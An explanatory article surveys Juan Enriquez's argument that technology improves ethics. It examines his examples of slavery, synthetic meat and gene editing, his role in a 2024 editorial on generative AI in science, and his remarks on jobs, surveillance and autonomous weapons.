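# Juan Enriquez on Artificial Intelligence: His Optimism and His Concerns

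## Who is Juan Enriquez, and why does he think technology improves ethics?

Juan Enriquez is a Mexican-American author, speaker and investor in the life sciences. He has written popular books on genetics, political fragmentation and the future of human evolution, and has given about ten TED talks. In *Right/Wrong: How Technology Transforms Our Ethics* (2020), he argues that new technology changes what people consider right and wrong, and that the change is mostly for the better. He has since applied the argument to artificial intelligence (AI), though only in scattered talks, interviews and short pieces.

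Enriquez earned two degrees at Harvard, ran Mexico City's urban development corporation and sat on the commission that negotiated a ceasefire with the Zapatista rebels in southern Mexico. He was the founding director of Harvard Business School's Life Sciences Project. According to the biography in MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021), he then moved into investment, founding Biotechonomy Ventures and later co-founding Excel Venture Management. Leigh Bureau's *Juan Enriquez*, a profile by the agency that books his lectures, lists AI among the firm's fields, along with the life sciences and neuroscience. This work led him to ethics. He told the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, that audiences asked him about ethics whenever he spoke about engineered life forms. He planned to answer with ten principles, but the book he published six years later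 contains no such list.

Enriquez is a techno-optimist, someone who believes that new technology, on the whole and over time, makes human life better. He also makes a more specific claim, that technology lets people behave better. He said so directly in a radio interview, Science Friday's *How Might Technology Shift Our Morality?* (2021), when the host asked whether technology was really the cause of people becoming more humane. He developed the idea using cases from energy, food and reproductive medicine, before the public boom in generative AI (systems that learn from large bodies of human-made material and produce new text, images, code or data).

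### The three premises

In January 2021, Enriquez summarized his book's argument for the Carnegie Council in three premises. The first is that people think they know right from wrong, but history often shows that they did not. The second is that even if they do know, right and wrong will probably change over time. The third is that technology changes the basic notion of right and wrong. He added that because technology is accelerating exponentially, moral notions may start to change exponentially too.

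Enriquez deliberately chooses extreme historical cases. Aztec and Maya priests cut out the hearts of living victims, with the approval of law and religion, because people believed that otherwise the rains would fail or the sun would not rise. Astronomy later removed this reason for sacrifice. Much more recently, crowds in Paris wore their best weekend clothes to public beheadings and bought food and postcards there, also with the approval of church and state.

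The first premise and the second are in tension. If the Aztecs were wrong, they were wrong about something that did not change when astronomy improved. If right and wrong themselves change, it is less clear that the Aztecs made a moral mistake at all. In *Right/Wrong*, Enriquez (2020) takes the first view. He writes that he is not a moral relativist and that a clear difference between right and wrong exists, but that societies need time, and often new technological options, to discover it and act on it. On this reading, slavery was always wrong, but what people accept and can practically do changes.

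The claim about speed has less support. Nobody has a unit for the rate of moral change, and faster invention does not by itself make people change their minds faster. At the Carnegie Council, Enriquez said only that this "may" happen. In the book, he concludes that technologies are changing exponentially, "ergo" ethics are too. The MIT Media Lab's announcement of his April 2021 talk there listed "three certainties", although Enriquez argues against certainty.

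### Humility and forgiveness

People today condemn ancestors who followed the norms of their time, but they have hindsight and options that those ancestors lacked. Later generations will have the same advantages when they judge people alive today. Enriquez therefore advises people to hold their moral judgements with more humility, because people with other technology may reverse them, and to forgive both the past and one another.

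Another of his reasons, he told the Carnegie Council, is that two people who are each certain leave a no man's land between them in which neither can learn anything. Two years before the book came out, he was already calling humility the necessary ingredient of hard conversations about ethics, and he held that people's norms change only through such conversations, according to Long Now Boston's *The Influence of Technology on our Moral Norms* (2018), a summary of one of his talks. He also argues, less obviously, that condemning everyone in a past society protects its worst offenders, because a truly cruel person can then hide behind the excuse that everybody did it.

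So Enriquez sets limits on forgiveness, which he illustrates with a case from South Carolina. A student arriving at the state's university around 1830 or 1840 would have heard from his preacher, his doctor and his parents that slavery was natural. Thomas Cooper, the chemist who ran the university, had no such excuse. He had been an abolitionist in Britain, but in South Carolina he wrote pamphlets defending slavery. Enriquez thinks the university should not have a library named after him. He is just as unforgiving about the present. In the same conversation, he called the separation of migrant children from their parents at the US border a crime against humanity, and he did not suggest that later generations might see it differently.

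That is defensible, since he wants humility in judging people who had little chance to know better, and Cooper plainly could have known better. But anyone in the middle of a moral dispute believes their own certainty is justified, and Enriquez gives no test for telling in advance whether it is. He would probably accept this criticism, since he described the book to the Carnegie Council as "crazy incomplete" and said he meant it to start debate.

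### Slavery and energy

Enriquez's most developed example is the abolition of slavery. Societies in China, Greece, India, Africa and the Americas enslaved people or held them in serfdom for thousands of years. Then, within decades, most countries made slavery illegal. Enriquez credits the abolitionists who risked their lives and reputations, among them Harriet Tubman and Harriet Beecher Stowe, but he suspects that a change in the energy supply helped them. By his figure, one barrel of oil holds the equivalent of five to ten years of human labour. With oil and engines of thousands of horsepower, an employer can get the work of many people without enslaving anyone. On Science Friday, he said that the two jet engines that carry a passenger from New York to California do the work of 320,000 rowers.

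A rough check suggests that Enriquez's barrel figure is the right order of magnitude, though on the generous side. A barrel of oil contains about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of heat. A labourer who keeps up 75 watts for eight hours delivers 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, so the barrel matches about 2,800 working days, or about eleven years at 250 days a year. With an engine that turns a third of the heat into motion, the barrel matches a little under four years of work.

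The dates are a bigger problem for his argument. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act abolishing slavery in most of its colonies. Commercial oil drilling in the United States began only in 1859. Coal and steam came early enough, and in the book Enriquez names the industrial revolution instead of oil, writing that the end of slavery is hard to conceive without it. But the steam engines in Lancashire mills did not replace the enslaved people who cut sugar cane in Jamaica.

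Some historians think Britain gave up the slave trade against its own economic interest. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade and the sugar colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament acted. He was answering Eric Williams, who had tied abolition to the economic decline of the West Indian plantations in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) and who still has defenders. If Drescher is right, something other than machines ended slavery in the British Empire. After emancipation, planters brought in indentured labourers from India, which also suggests that machines had not made such labour unnecessary. That system lasted into the twentieth century, and indentured servitude is one of the practices that Enriquez says began to go away with the new energy.

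A weaker version of his claim still holds. Industry made Britain rich, and a rich country can pay for a costly moral decision more easily than a poor one can. Parliament, for example, voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners. Enriquez himself often says that technology gives people the means to be more generous. In this version, though, the abolitionists supplied the motive, and technology only made it more affordable to act on.

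Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist who hosted the Carnegie Council event, raised a different objection, that technology had also rescued slavery. He said slavery in the United States was about to become unprofitable when Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, a machine from the 1790s that separates cotton fibre from the seeds. Cleaning cotton by hand had been the bottleneck. With the gin, planters could sell as much cotton as they could grow, and they still needed people to grow and pick it. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860.

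Enriquez did not dispute the history. He replied that he had never meant to suggest that every technology leads to a better outcome, and that people can misuse technology in extremely dangerous ways, citing autonomous weapons as an example. He conceded a good deal, but "misuse" does not quite describe the cotton gin, which did exactly what Whitney had designed it to do. It made slavery more profitable because it mechanised one step of the work and raised the demand for labour in the steps before and after it. Oil and steam help enslaved people only where they replace work that people would otherwise be forced to do. Enriquez does not state this condition, although his account of why technology improves ethics depends on it.

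### Meat, marriage and birth

He also applies the argument to eating meat today. People now eat animals with a good conscience, he says, because the alternatives have been poor or expensive. He predicts that once synthetic meat is cheaper and better, their grandchildren will look at pictures of a Fourth of July barbecue, or of a steakhouse with its racks of ageing beef, and see savagery. He says people slaughter six billion animals a year. The driving force is again a falling price. He told the Carnegie Council that a synthetic burger cost $380,000 in 2013, $30 in 2015 and about $9 at Whole Foods the week before he spoke.

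His figures vary. On Science Friday five months later, they were $320,000, $30 and $7. In an audio summary of Enriquez's *Right/Wrong* for the Next Big Idea Club, a book subscription service, they are $230,000, $30 and $3. A bigger problem is that the series seems to combine two different products. The 2013 burger was cultured meat, which scientists had grown from cattle cells in a laboratory. US regulators cleared no cultured meat for sale until 2023, so whatever Whole Foods was selling for $9 in January 2021 was almost certainly made from plants, like the "impossible" burgers at Burger King that Enriquez mentions alongside it. Long Now Boston's summary of the 2018 talk describes even the $30 burger as an artificial "beef-like" protein.

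This matters less for the moral argument, because a cheap soya burger would spare the cow as well as one grown from her cells. But this does remove the evidence that the price of a cell-grown burger fell from hundreds of thousands of dollars to single figures, and with it the main reason to expect the change of heart soon. Enriquez does allow for delay. He writes in the book that unethical practices may linger, even after people have clearly identified them, where technology does not keep pushing costs down. He refers there to Baumol's disease, the economist William Baumol's observation that costs keep rising in work that machines cannot speed up.

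Enriquez credits television, radio, film and travel with changing attitudes to gay marriage. Nothing became cheaper in this case, but people saw more of how others lived, until it was hard to treat gay people as strangers. Enriquez grew up in Mexico and went to a Jesuit school, where people he respected taught him that discriminating against gay people was right. He says he was raised to be "a little bigot" and might have remained one without his exposure to the United States. By his figures, two-thirds of Americans opposed gay marriage in 1997 and two-thirds supported it by 2017. Gallup's figures are similar, with 27 per cent in favour in 1996 and 64 per cent in 2017.

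This is plausible, but technology plays a smaller part here than in the story about oil. Americans had watched television for half a century before majority opinion changed. Enriquez himself says that the AIDS crisis drove gay people to come out and demand a hearing, and that others suddenly learned they had a gay uncle or cousin. Film and television also reach countries where, as Long Now Boston's summary notes, gay people still face prison or death. Media can show gay people to viewers who would never have met one, but they do not seem to determine how those viewers respond.

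In reproductive medicine, technology made possible acts that nobody had been able to perform. Reliable contraception separated sex from conception. In vitro fertilisation separated conception from physical contact, and frozen embryos mean that twins can be born decades apart. Enriquez imagines describing all this to his grandparents at the age of twenty and thinks they would have called it wrong, whereas many people now regard it as a right. He expects gene editing to become accepted in the same way. People were outraged when a Chinese scientist edited the genes of embryos that became living children, but a grandchild with cancer may one day ask why nobody removed the genes responsible. These examples show that norms change, but they are poor evidence that norms improve, since someone who objects to editing embryos will see the same changes as a decline. Enriquez told the Carnegie Council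 that whether his listeners approved of any one of these technologies was beside the point.

### Waking up in a hundred years

Enriquez tests whether people are optimists by asking if they would hibernate for a hundred years, assuming it were safe. His own answer at the Carnegie Council was "Hell, yes!" He does not expect to wake up in a nuclear wasteland. He points to the long decline of violence, torture and burning at the stake, which still exist but have lost much of their legitimacy. He thinks things are moving in the right direction, "with ups and downs".

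The question reveals a person's attitude well enough, but it covers only the state of the world on one morning a century away. A person could say yes and still expect terrible decades in between, which the sleeper would miss. The word "safely" also removes part of the risk, because someone has to keep the sleeper alive. Enriquez does not think the century in between is safe. Minutes later he said that people underestimate the danger of nuclear weapons, and that future generations will ask why anyone tolerated single leaders with the power to end most life on earth. He believes in moral progress and said that an optimist has to assume it, and his argument does treat it as an assumption.

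### Where right and wrong come from

Wallach also had a more fundamental question than the one about the cotton gin. He did not much mind that the book never uses terms from academic ethics, such as "consequentialism" (judging acts by their results) or "deontology" (judging them by duties and rules). But he wanted to know where right and wrong come from, since Enriquez says that technology forces ethics to evolve and also that he is not a relativist.

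Enriquez answered with the Golden Rule, to treat others as you wish to be treated. He said it was about as close as one can get to a rule shared across religions, and cited the writer Karen Armstrong, who has looked for such common ground. In his account, the rule stays fixed, but people's understanding of decent, respectful and just treatment changes, as does the range of people they apply it to. He sees progress largely as ceasing to view big groups as "the others". He gave the example of the US government no longer calling non-citizens "aliens", and said it is easier to cage the children of aliens than the children of human beings.

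This answer is better than the book's talk of shifting goalposts suggests. It explains how slavery could be wrong in every century, even when nearly everyone accepted it, because slaveholders would not have wanted to be slaves. It also gives technology a clear and modest role. Machines do not produce the standard, but they can make it easier to live up to, and the media can make distant people harder to ignore.

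The Golden Rule does not settle who counts as an "other", and Enriquez's own cases depend on the answer. His prediction about meat assumes that the rule covers cattle, at least once sparing them requires little sacrifice. The dispute over editing embryos is partly about whether the rule covers them. Enriquez expects people to keep extending the rule to more beings, and the past two centuries give him some support where humans are concerned. But his forecast is about what people will do, and it does not establish how far they ought to extend the rule.

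### From genes and burgers to AI

AI is only a small part of the early versions of the thesis. In the introduction to *Right/Wrong*, Enriquez lists an AI that challenges humanity, synthetic biology, ever more powerful weapons and climate change among the good reasons to fear technology and examine it hard. He then turns to the benefits he thinks people overlook, using slavery, television, clean energy and meat as examples.

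In November 2022 Enriquez gave a talk called "Evolving technology changes ethics" at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He was speaking at the second of CERN's Sparks! public forums, whose theme was future technology for health. The first, in September 2021, was about AI, but CERN's report on it, *Sparking the future of artificial intelligence*, does not name him as a speaker. CERN's *Sparks! Talks* lists him on the 2022 programme with a speaker from the AI company DeepMind, and describes his subject as the importance of ethics and how its definition will change. He was also one of six guests on a CERN podcast about the ethics of health technology. The podcast covered machine-learning systems so opaque that even specialists do not understand them, but its published description attributes no view to Enriquez. *New Scientific Technologies* (2023), an article for children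 that he co-wrote after the forum, repeats the argument that new options make old choices look wrong. Its examples are electric cars, synthetic meat and gene editing, and it leaves AI out.

Enriquez makes the link to AI explicit in a current lecture, offered through the Leigh Bureau, which applies the principles of *Right/Wrong* to breakthroughs "from gene editing to synthetic meat, to generative AI and quantum computing". He again advises humility and forgiveness, and adds caution. The bureau's description does not name any current practice that generative AI would make people ashamed of, the way cheap synthetic meat is supposed to make them ashamed of eating at steakhouses.

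## What does he hope AI will bring, and what limits does he support?

Enriquez treats AI mainly as an opportunity, but his most detailed hopes are for biology. The Leigh Bureau offers five of his lectures and mentions AI in the description of only one. In the others he predicts faster vaccines, replacement organs that doctors can grow on demand, people who edit their own memories, and redesigned humans who can live on other planets. He is also writing a book with Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, about new instruments for mapping and altering the brain. Long Now Boston's *Redesigning Humanity* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Enriquez that March, also has only one sentence about AI in a long description of how people now direct evolution.

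The theme of one of the lectures is that genetic code is replacing digital code as the language that creates wealth, and that the digital language is "already falling behind". That looks premature, since venture investors have put far more money into AI than into biotechnology in recent years. But the fields need not compete. Enriquez thinks of life as code that people can digitise and rewrite, and AI is an obvious tool for reading that code.

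### His firm's interest in AI

Enriquez has a financial reason to want AI to succeed because Excel Venture Management invests in it, but AI does not seem to be the firm's main business. The Leigh Bureau lists startups that he and his partners backed or co-founded, and these made synthetic life forms, programmable cells, desktop RNA printers, stapled peptides (short protein fragments chemically locked into shape) and portable brain readers. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Juan Enriquez, BA, MBA* describes Excel as a life-sciences investor without mentioning AI.

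His financial interest is a reason to discount his enthusiasm a little, but it does not show that money shaped his views. He was already optimistic about technology in general. He has also signed a call for AI developers to publish their training data, which many of them would rather keep secret. Signing it probably did little harm to his own interests, because a biotechnology investor's companies are more likely to use large AI models than to sell them.

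### Slowing technology down

At the Carnegie Council in January 2021, Kit McDonnell of the agricultural technology startup Enko Chem asked Enriquez to argue for slower technology and science, in the spirit of the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. McDonnell said biotechnology companies had needed to respond quickly to COVID-19, but communication apps had recently helped the people who attacked the US Capitol.

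Enriquez said that slowing technology is very hard. It is possible in certain areas and countries, he said, but a global moratorium on rapid communication technologies would be very difficult. He thought the task was to create "ethics, legitimacy, transparency, and accountability". He did not mind people holding different opinions, but he objected to people using bots, false voices and fake narratives as weapons, and to people publishing things without being accountable for them.

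McDonnell had asked about the merits of going slower, but Enriquez mostly discussed whether it was possible. He was surely right about communication technology, since billions of people already had phones. A halt is easier when only a few laboratories can do the work. In 1974, for example, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, and it held until they met at Asilomar, California, the next year to agree on safeguards. Training the most powerful AI models also takes resources that few organisations have. Enriquez was not discussing such models in 2021, so his answer is weak evidence of what he would say about pausing them.

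As an example of accountability, he cited the lawsuits that voting-machine companies were bringing over false claims about the 2020 election. He called the lawsuits "a shot across the bow". One of the companies, Dominion Voting Systems, later won a $787.5 million settlement from Fox News. Lawsuits can work against a wealthy, identifiable broadcaster, but they work much less well against anonymous bots because the victim first has to find out who runs them.

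Enriquez also pointed to a benefit of the same technology, saying that the reaction to George Floyd's death in 2020 would never have been so strong if people had not all had a broadcast studio in their pockets. The Minneapolis police first reported that Floyd died after a "medical incident", but a bystander's phone video showed an officer kneeling on his neck. Halting fast communication would have stopped that video as well as the lies.

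But the video had its effect because viewers believed it. Generative AI has since made convincing fakes easy to produce, which also helps guilty people dismiss real recordings as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". It makes Enriquez's demand for transparency more urgent than it was in 2021, because the public now needs a way to recognise real footage as well as false voices.

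### The 2024 editorial

Three years later, in May 2024, Enriquez was one of 24 people who signed Blau, Cerf and colleagues' *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, an editorial in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The editorial sets out detailed transparency and accountability rules for scientific research.

Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, convened the group. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI in Research Recommendations Released by Experts Convened by NAS-APPC-Sunnylands* (2024), it met online in November 2023 and then for four days in February 2024 at Sunnylands, an estate in Rancho Mirage, California. Nobel laureates Harold Varmus and David Baltimore told the members how scientists had handled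 dangerous pathogens and gene editing. The conveners had used the same kind of retreat to prepare for international summits on editing human genomes. The group included scientists, lawyers, ethicists, publishers, and people from companies that build AI, such as Vinton Cerf of Google and Mary Gray of Microsoft Research.

Blau and colleagues begin with what AI gives science. It is speeding up discoveries and analyses, they write, and generative systems can converse naturally with scientists, solve new types of problems and produce novel ideas. They give no example of a discovery, and most of the editorial is about protecting research from AI's side effects. In their view, generative AI makes it harder to:

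- confirm that generated content, reviews and analyses are true;
- tell which work came from a machine and which from a person;
- make sure that researchers disclose their use of AI;
- replicate studies;
- find and reduce biases that come from algorithms and training data.

Jamieson and McNutt explain in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science in the Age of Generative AI* that these problems make one another worse. Scientists catch errors by repeating and criticising each other's work, which requires seeing the data and methods. A researcher who relies on an opaque model cannot fully disclose how it reached a result. The model may also generate plausible but false data or references, and people tend to defer to computers even when they have evidence against the output.

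The editorial's answer is five principles, with separate duties for scientists and model makers in the first three.

| Principle | What scientists should do | What model makers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and attribution | Name the AI tools and settings; separate human from AI contributions; cite earlier work even if the AI omits it | Publish details of models and their training data; make each version citable; keep long-term archives |
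| Verification | Take responsibility for accuracy; validate AI-assisted results; test for bias | Disclose what a system cannot verify; provide reliable estimates of confidence; correct biases |
| Documentation of AI-generated data | Label synthetic data and images; never present them as real observations | Label synthetic training data; monitor what happens when models learn from AI output |
| Ethics and equity | Limit harm; respect privacy, consent and intellectual property; promote fair access | Accept the same duties |
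| Continuous oversight | Monitor AI's effects on science with industry, government and the public; adapt the rules | Take part in the monitoring; make systems more truthful and easier to explain |

The group opposes using AI without careful human oversight in decisions about peer review, careers or research funding. This is the clearest limit on what people may use AI for, and it comes under ethics and equity. Most of the other duties concern how people check and report their use of AI.

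### An example with synthetic scans

Suppose a hospital team is building software to detect a rare brain tumour and has scans from only 400 people. The team sets aside 200 scans for testing. It trains a generative model on the other 200, uses it to produce 2,000 synthetic scans, and trains the detector on those 200 scans and the synthetic ones. The detector classifies 180 of the 200 test scans correctly, or 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

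Under the disclosure principle, the paper has to name the generative model, its version and its settings. The documentation principle requires a label on every synthetic scan. Without labels, someone could add the 2,000 synthetic scans to the test and count them as patients. If the detector still scored 90 per cent, the margin of error would seem to shrink to about 1.3 points, even though nobody had scanned any more people.

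Verification takes more work. The team has to keep the test scans away from both the generative model and the detector, or near-copies of test patients may end up in the training data. It should also check the results separately for different groups of patients. If only three of the 200 training scans came from children, the model had little data on children's brains, and adding 2,000 synthetic scans will not fix that.

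If the generative model is a commercial product, another laboratory can repeat the work exactly only while the company keeps that version available. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a journal can reject a paper that hides its synthetic data but cannot make a company archive an old model or publish its training data. Jamieson and McNutt acknowledge the difficulty. They note that large corporations were already selling AI, whereas they were not yet selling genome editing when scientists drew up principles for it, and they leave open whether competition will encourage or discourage safeguards.

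### How much of the editorial is his?

A joint text does not show which points Enriquez proposed and which he only accepted. The signatories are listed alphabetically, so his place as third does not indicate his role. The call to keep revising the rules resembles his view that technology changes ethics, but it may also have come from a historical paper the group commissioned, which recommended regular scrutiny of new technologies.

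The group's call for scientists to remain "steadfast" in honouring the norms of science fits less well with Enriquez's argument for humility about moral rules, because he expects technology to overturn norms. He could treat scientific norms as he treats the Golden Rule, as fixed standards that people come to understand differently. Jamieson and McNutt take roughly that view of science.

The editorial tells scientists to follow existing regulations and help develop new ones, which is consistent with what Enriquez said in 2021. It does not call for a pause in AI development, although a widely publicised open letter had asked for a six-month pause more than a year earlier. Its rules are for research papers, so they do not show what he thinks governments should do about the most powerful models.

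### The proposed council and his National Academies work

Blau and colleagues also proposed that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, create a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science. The council would study how scientists use AI, watch for new threats to scientific norms and regularly update its guidance.

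The model was the existing Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust. *New Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust Established* (Frueh, 2021) lists Enriquez as one of its 17 founding members. Three of the other signatories were also founding members: McNutt, Jamieson and John Hennessy, then the chair of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Enriquez was still a member in 2026, according to the biographies in the National Academies' *The Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust*.

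The Academies do not appear to have created the AI council under the proposed name. The older council itself held a public panel in October 2025 on aligning the use of AI with the norms of science. The agenda, the National Academies' *Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust* (2025), lists four outside speakers and half an hour of questions from council members.

The National Academies have since planned a separate committee, described in their *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*. It will hold public sessions on reproducibility, authorship and peer review, and a small group of experts will write papers on these issues. The committee will address many of the same issues as the 2024 proposal, but the Academies do not present it as a result of that proposal and have not promised the regularly updated guidance that the signatories wanted. In September 2026 the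 committee was still "in formation" and had no published members, so there is no sign yet that Enriquez will sit on it.

His Leigh Bureau biography says he serves on "two blue ribbon National Academies commissions on the impact of AI", without naming them. One may be the group behind the editorial, and the other may be the older strategic council, although it covers research integrity in general. Long Now Boston says only that he serves on strategic councils at the academies of science and medicine, and the National Academies' biography of him mentions no commission on AI.

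## What does he say about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons?

The editorial Enriquez signed in 2024 was about research. He has discussed AI's wider dangers mostly in talks and conversations, and has said far more about privacy than about jobs or weapons.

### Jobs

In January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Enriquez and Mark Abdollahian, who runs an analytics company and teaches at Claremont Graduate University, were guests on a podcast about the chatbot. The publisher's description, in the Tallberg Foundation's *Ask ChatGPT* (2023), lists jobs, creativity, innovation and how people might soon live as the topics. It quotes neither guest, and there appears to be no published transcript of the 38-minute episode. The subtitle, "How worried should we be?", is the podcast's question and does not show how worried Enriquez was.

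His closest written remarks on work date from 2020, before ChatGPT. In the audio summary of his book, Enriquez said that machines make some things less labour-intensive, so "maybe you can now afford to be more generous toward others". For example, he said the world now produces enough calories for everyone, which leaves no excuse for famine. He concluded that the ethics of economics used to be about managing scarce resources and is now about distributing resources fairly.

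This extends his account of how energy replaced forced labour. But a manacled rower loses nothing when an engine replaces him, while a translator replaced by software loses her income. Suppose a company pays ten translators $50,000 a year each. It buys translation software for $50,000 a year and keeps two translators to check the output. Its costs fall from $500,000 to $150,000, so its owners or customers gain $350,000 a year, while the other eight translators lose $400,000 in wages. The gain would cover most of that loss if the owners or customers passed it on to the translators, but nothing requires them to.

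Enriquez was right that the question is how to distribute the gains, but he suggested no tax, benefit or other way of doing so. His own example should have made him more cautious, because United Nations agencies estimated in 2025 that about 673 million people had gone hungry in 2024, in a world with enough food for all of them. In 2020 he presented the replacement of labour only as something that lets people behave better, not as a danger.

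Some early evidence on how generative AI affects employment comes from an August 2025 study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used US payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

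Some forecasts are much worse. James Hutson, who heads research on human-centred AI at Lindenwood University, predicts "widespread unemployment" unless governments intervene, and he thinks technical training will not be nearly enough. Unlike Enriquez, he says who should act. His forecast appears in *The Essays*, a collection of expert opinion from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center.

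### The electronic tattoo

Enriquez has been warning about surveillance since at least 2010, when the online magazine Edge asked how the internet was changing the way people think. In his answer, *Immortality*, Enriquez (2010) wrote that the internet had made everyone immortal. Archaeologists piece together the past from arrowheads, bones and fragments of sentences, but future scholars would be able to see what messages a person received on a given morning and which ones they read, ignored, deleted or forwarded. He expected these scholars to find the richest material at Google, Microsoft, the credit bureaus and the NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications.

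Three years later, he popularised the name "electronic tattoo" in a short TED talk, *Your online life, permanent as a tattoo* (Enriquez, 2013). He argued that social media, mobile phones and satellite navigation tell strangers about people without a word, as tattoos do, and that facial recognition makes the record hard to hide from. Someone can photograph a man in a bar, get his name and download his records before speaking to him. Enriquez also described a shop camera that links a customer's face to her social media, so that an assistant can offer her five black dresses. He reversed Andy Warhol's prediction that everyone would be famous for 15 minutes, wondering whether people would soon be anonymous for only that long.

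He took most of his advice in the talk from Greek myths. He compared trying to repair a reputation to Sisyphus rolling the same rock uphill forever, and advised people to be careful what they post. Orpheus lost his wife by looking back at her, so Enriquez suggested it might be wise not to look too far into the past of those you love. His last lesson came from the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, who told thugs from the military junta who were threatening him that it would be original to threaten someone with immortality. Enriquez said everyone now faces that threat from electronic tattoos.

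The main change was in the price of storage. In *Digital Tat*, another answer for Edge, Enriquez (2013) pointed out that people used to record over security tapes after a few minutes or hours because keeping them was expensive. Once storage cost almost nothing, they kept everything. He also noted that there are few high-definition videos of the September 11 attacks because the cameras were so rare in 2001.

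In January 2021, Enriquez told the Carnegie Council that what historians know about Queen Elizabeth, Beethoven and Mozart, after searching their letters for every detail, is "trivial" compared with what searches, dating profiles and card payments reveal about anyone today. That record also "lives after you die", he said, so grandchildren will be able to look up their grandmother's sexual preferences and what their grandfather spent his money on, and they will judge both by the standards of their own time.

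Enriquez's point about the tattoo connects to his argument about ethics. In 2010 he wrote that people forgive and mostly forget the failings of mortals after they die, but not those of the Greek gods. If nobody's failings disappear any more, later generations will have to deliberately forgive what they would once have forgotten. People who keep perfect records of one another therefore need the forgiveness he calls for more than their ancestors did.

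He was less persuasive about the permanence of online data. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible. Companies also delete data when keeping it becomes a liability. In the TED talk, Enriquez mentioned Face.com, a facial recognition company with about 18 billion faces that Facebook bought in 2012. In November 2021 Facebook said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It had already agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law. Copies may survive elsewhere, and people cannot count on deletion, but the law can get some of this data removed.

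### Does careful posting protect anyone?

In 2021, Enriquez offered a remedy for individuals. He tells young people to put out only what they would be comfortable making public, and he follows this rule himself on Facebook and Twitter because "you have to assume there is going to be no privacy there". This is sensible advice about posts. It is easy to follow and would have spared many people an embarrassing conversation with an employer.

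But much of the record comes from sources other than posts. In 2013 Enriquez wrote that people leave their portraits "voluntarily and involuntarily", and he listed road tolls, sensors and other people's cameras among the sources. Someone who has never opened a social media account still appears in all of these. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched an image from a shop's camera to an old driving-licence photo. Williams could not have prevented this by posting less. Enriquez had treated misidentification as a joke in the TED talk.

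Science Friday's introduction to Enriquez's 2021 interview raised a more futuristic concern, that machines that interpret brain activity could violate privacy. People don't post this kind of data about themselves. Enriquez's own partners have backed portable brain readers, among other products.

AI can also infer things that a person never disclosed. In March 2013, a month after the TED talk, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published a study of 58,000 Facebook users. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, their model could identify which was which 88 per cent of the time from the pages each had "liked". Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly connected with being gay. These users may have been comfortable making each "like" public, so Enriquez's rule would have allowed all of their likes.

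Another difficulty is that if right and wrong change as much as he says, people cannot know which of their posts will shame them in fifty years. He expects later generations to find the family barbecue savage, yet even careful people share pictures of one today. He accepts this, and told the Carnegie Council that he would surely do things that look terrible in 10 or 20 years. So the rule protects people from the judgment of their contemporaries, but they have to rely on later generations to forgive them.

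One of the two questions Enriquez was answering in 2021 came from Jessica Kahn, an audience member, who asked whether data scientists should take something like the Hippocratic oath, given the harm that private firms had caused by misusing data. Enriquez called the debate on data privacy "really, really important" but did not say whether he favoured an oath. An oath might not help much. In *Book review*, a critical assessment of *Right/Wrong*, Henrickson quotes the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's finding that nothing happens to people who break ethics codes and that reading the codes does not significantly affect software developers' decisions. A law with penalties, like the one in Illinois, has a better record.

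Generative AI has widened the gap in his advice. People tell chatbots things they would never post, and deleting a conversation does not always remove it. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order stayed in force for several months. AI also makes old data more revealing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these harmless-looking records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

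### Autonomous weapons and Asimov's rule

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives the classic sequence for an artificial agent as sense, model, plan and act. For an armed drone, this could mean filming the ground, classifying a shape as a tank, choosing it as the target and firing. A fully autonomous drone completes the sequence without stopping before the last step for a person to approve the attack.

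Wendell Wallach, the host, brought up autonomous weapons at the Carnegie Council in 2021. He feared they could cause an "accident" that would undo much of the progress he otherwise expected, and he asked whether Enriquez would reject any technology on ethical grounds. Enriquez replied that making weapons more and more autonomous violates one of Isaac Asimov's rules, that robots should not hurt people. He called it "an incredibly dangerous thing to be playing with".

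Asimov, a science fiction writer, set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The first forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Enriquez quoted only the beginning of the first law. The part about inaction can conflict with the ban on injuring people, since a robot guarding a school might have to injure a gunman to keep him from harming the children.

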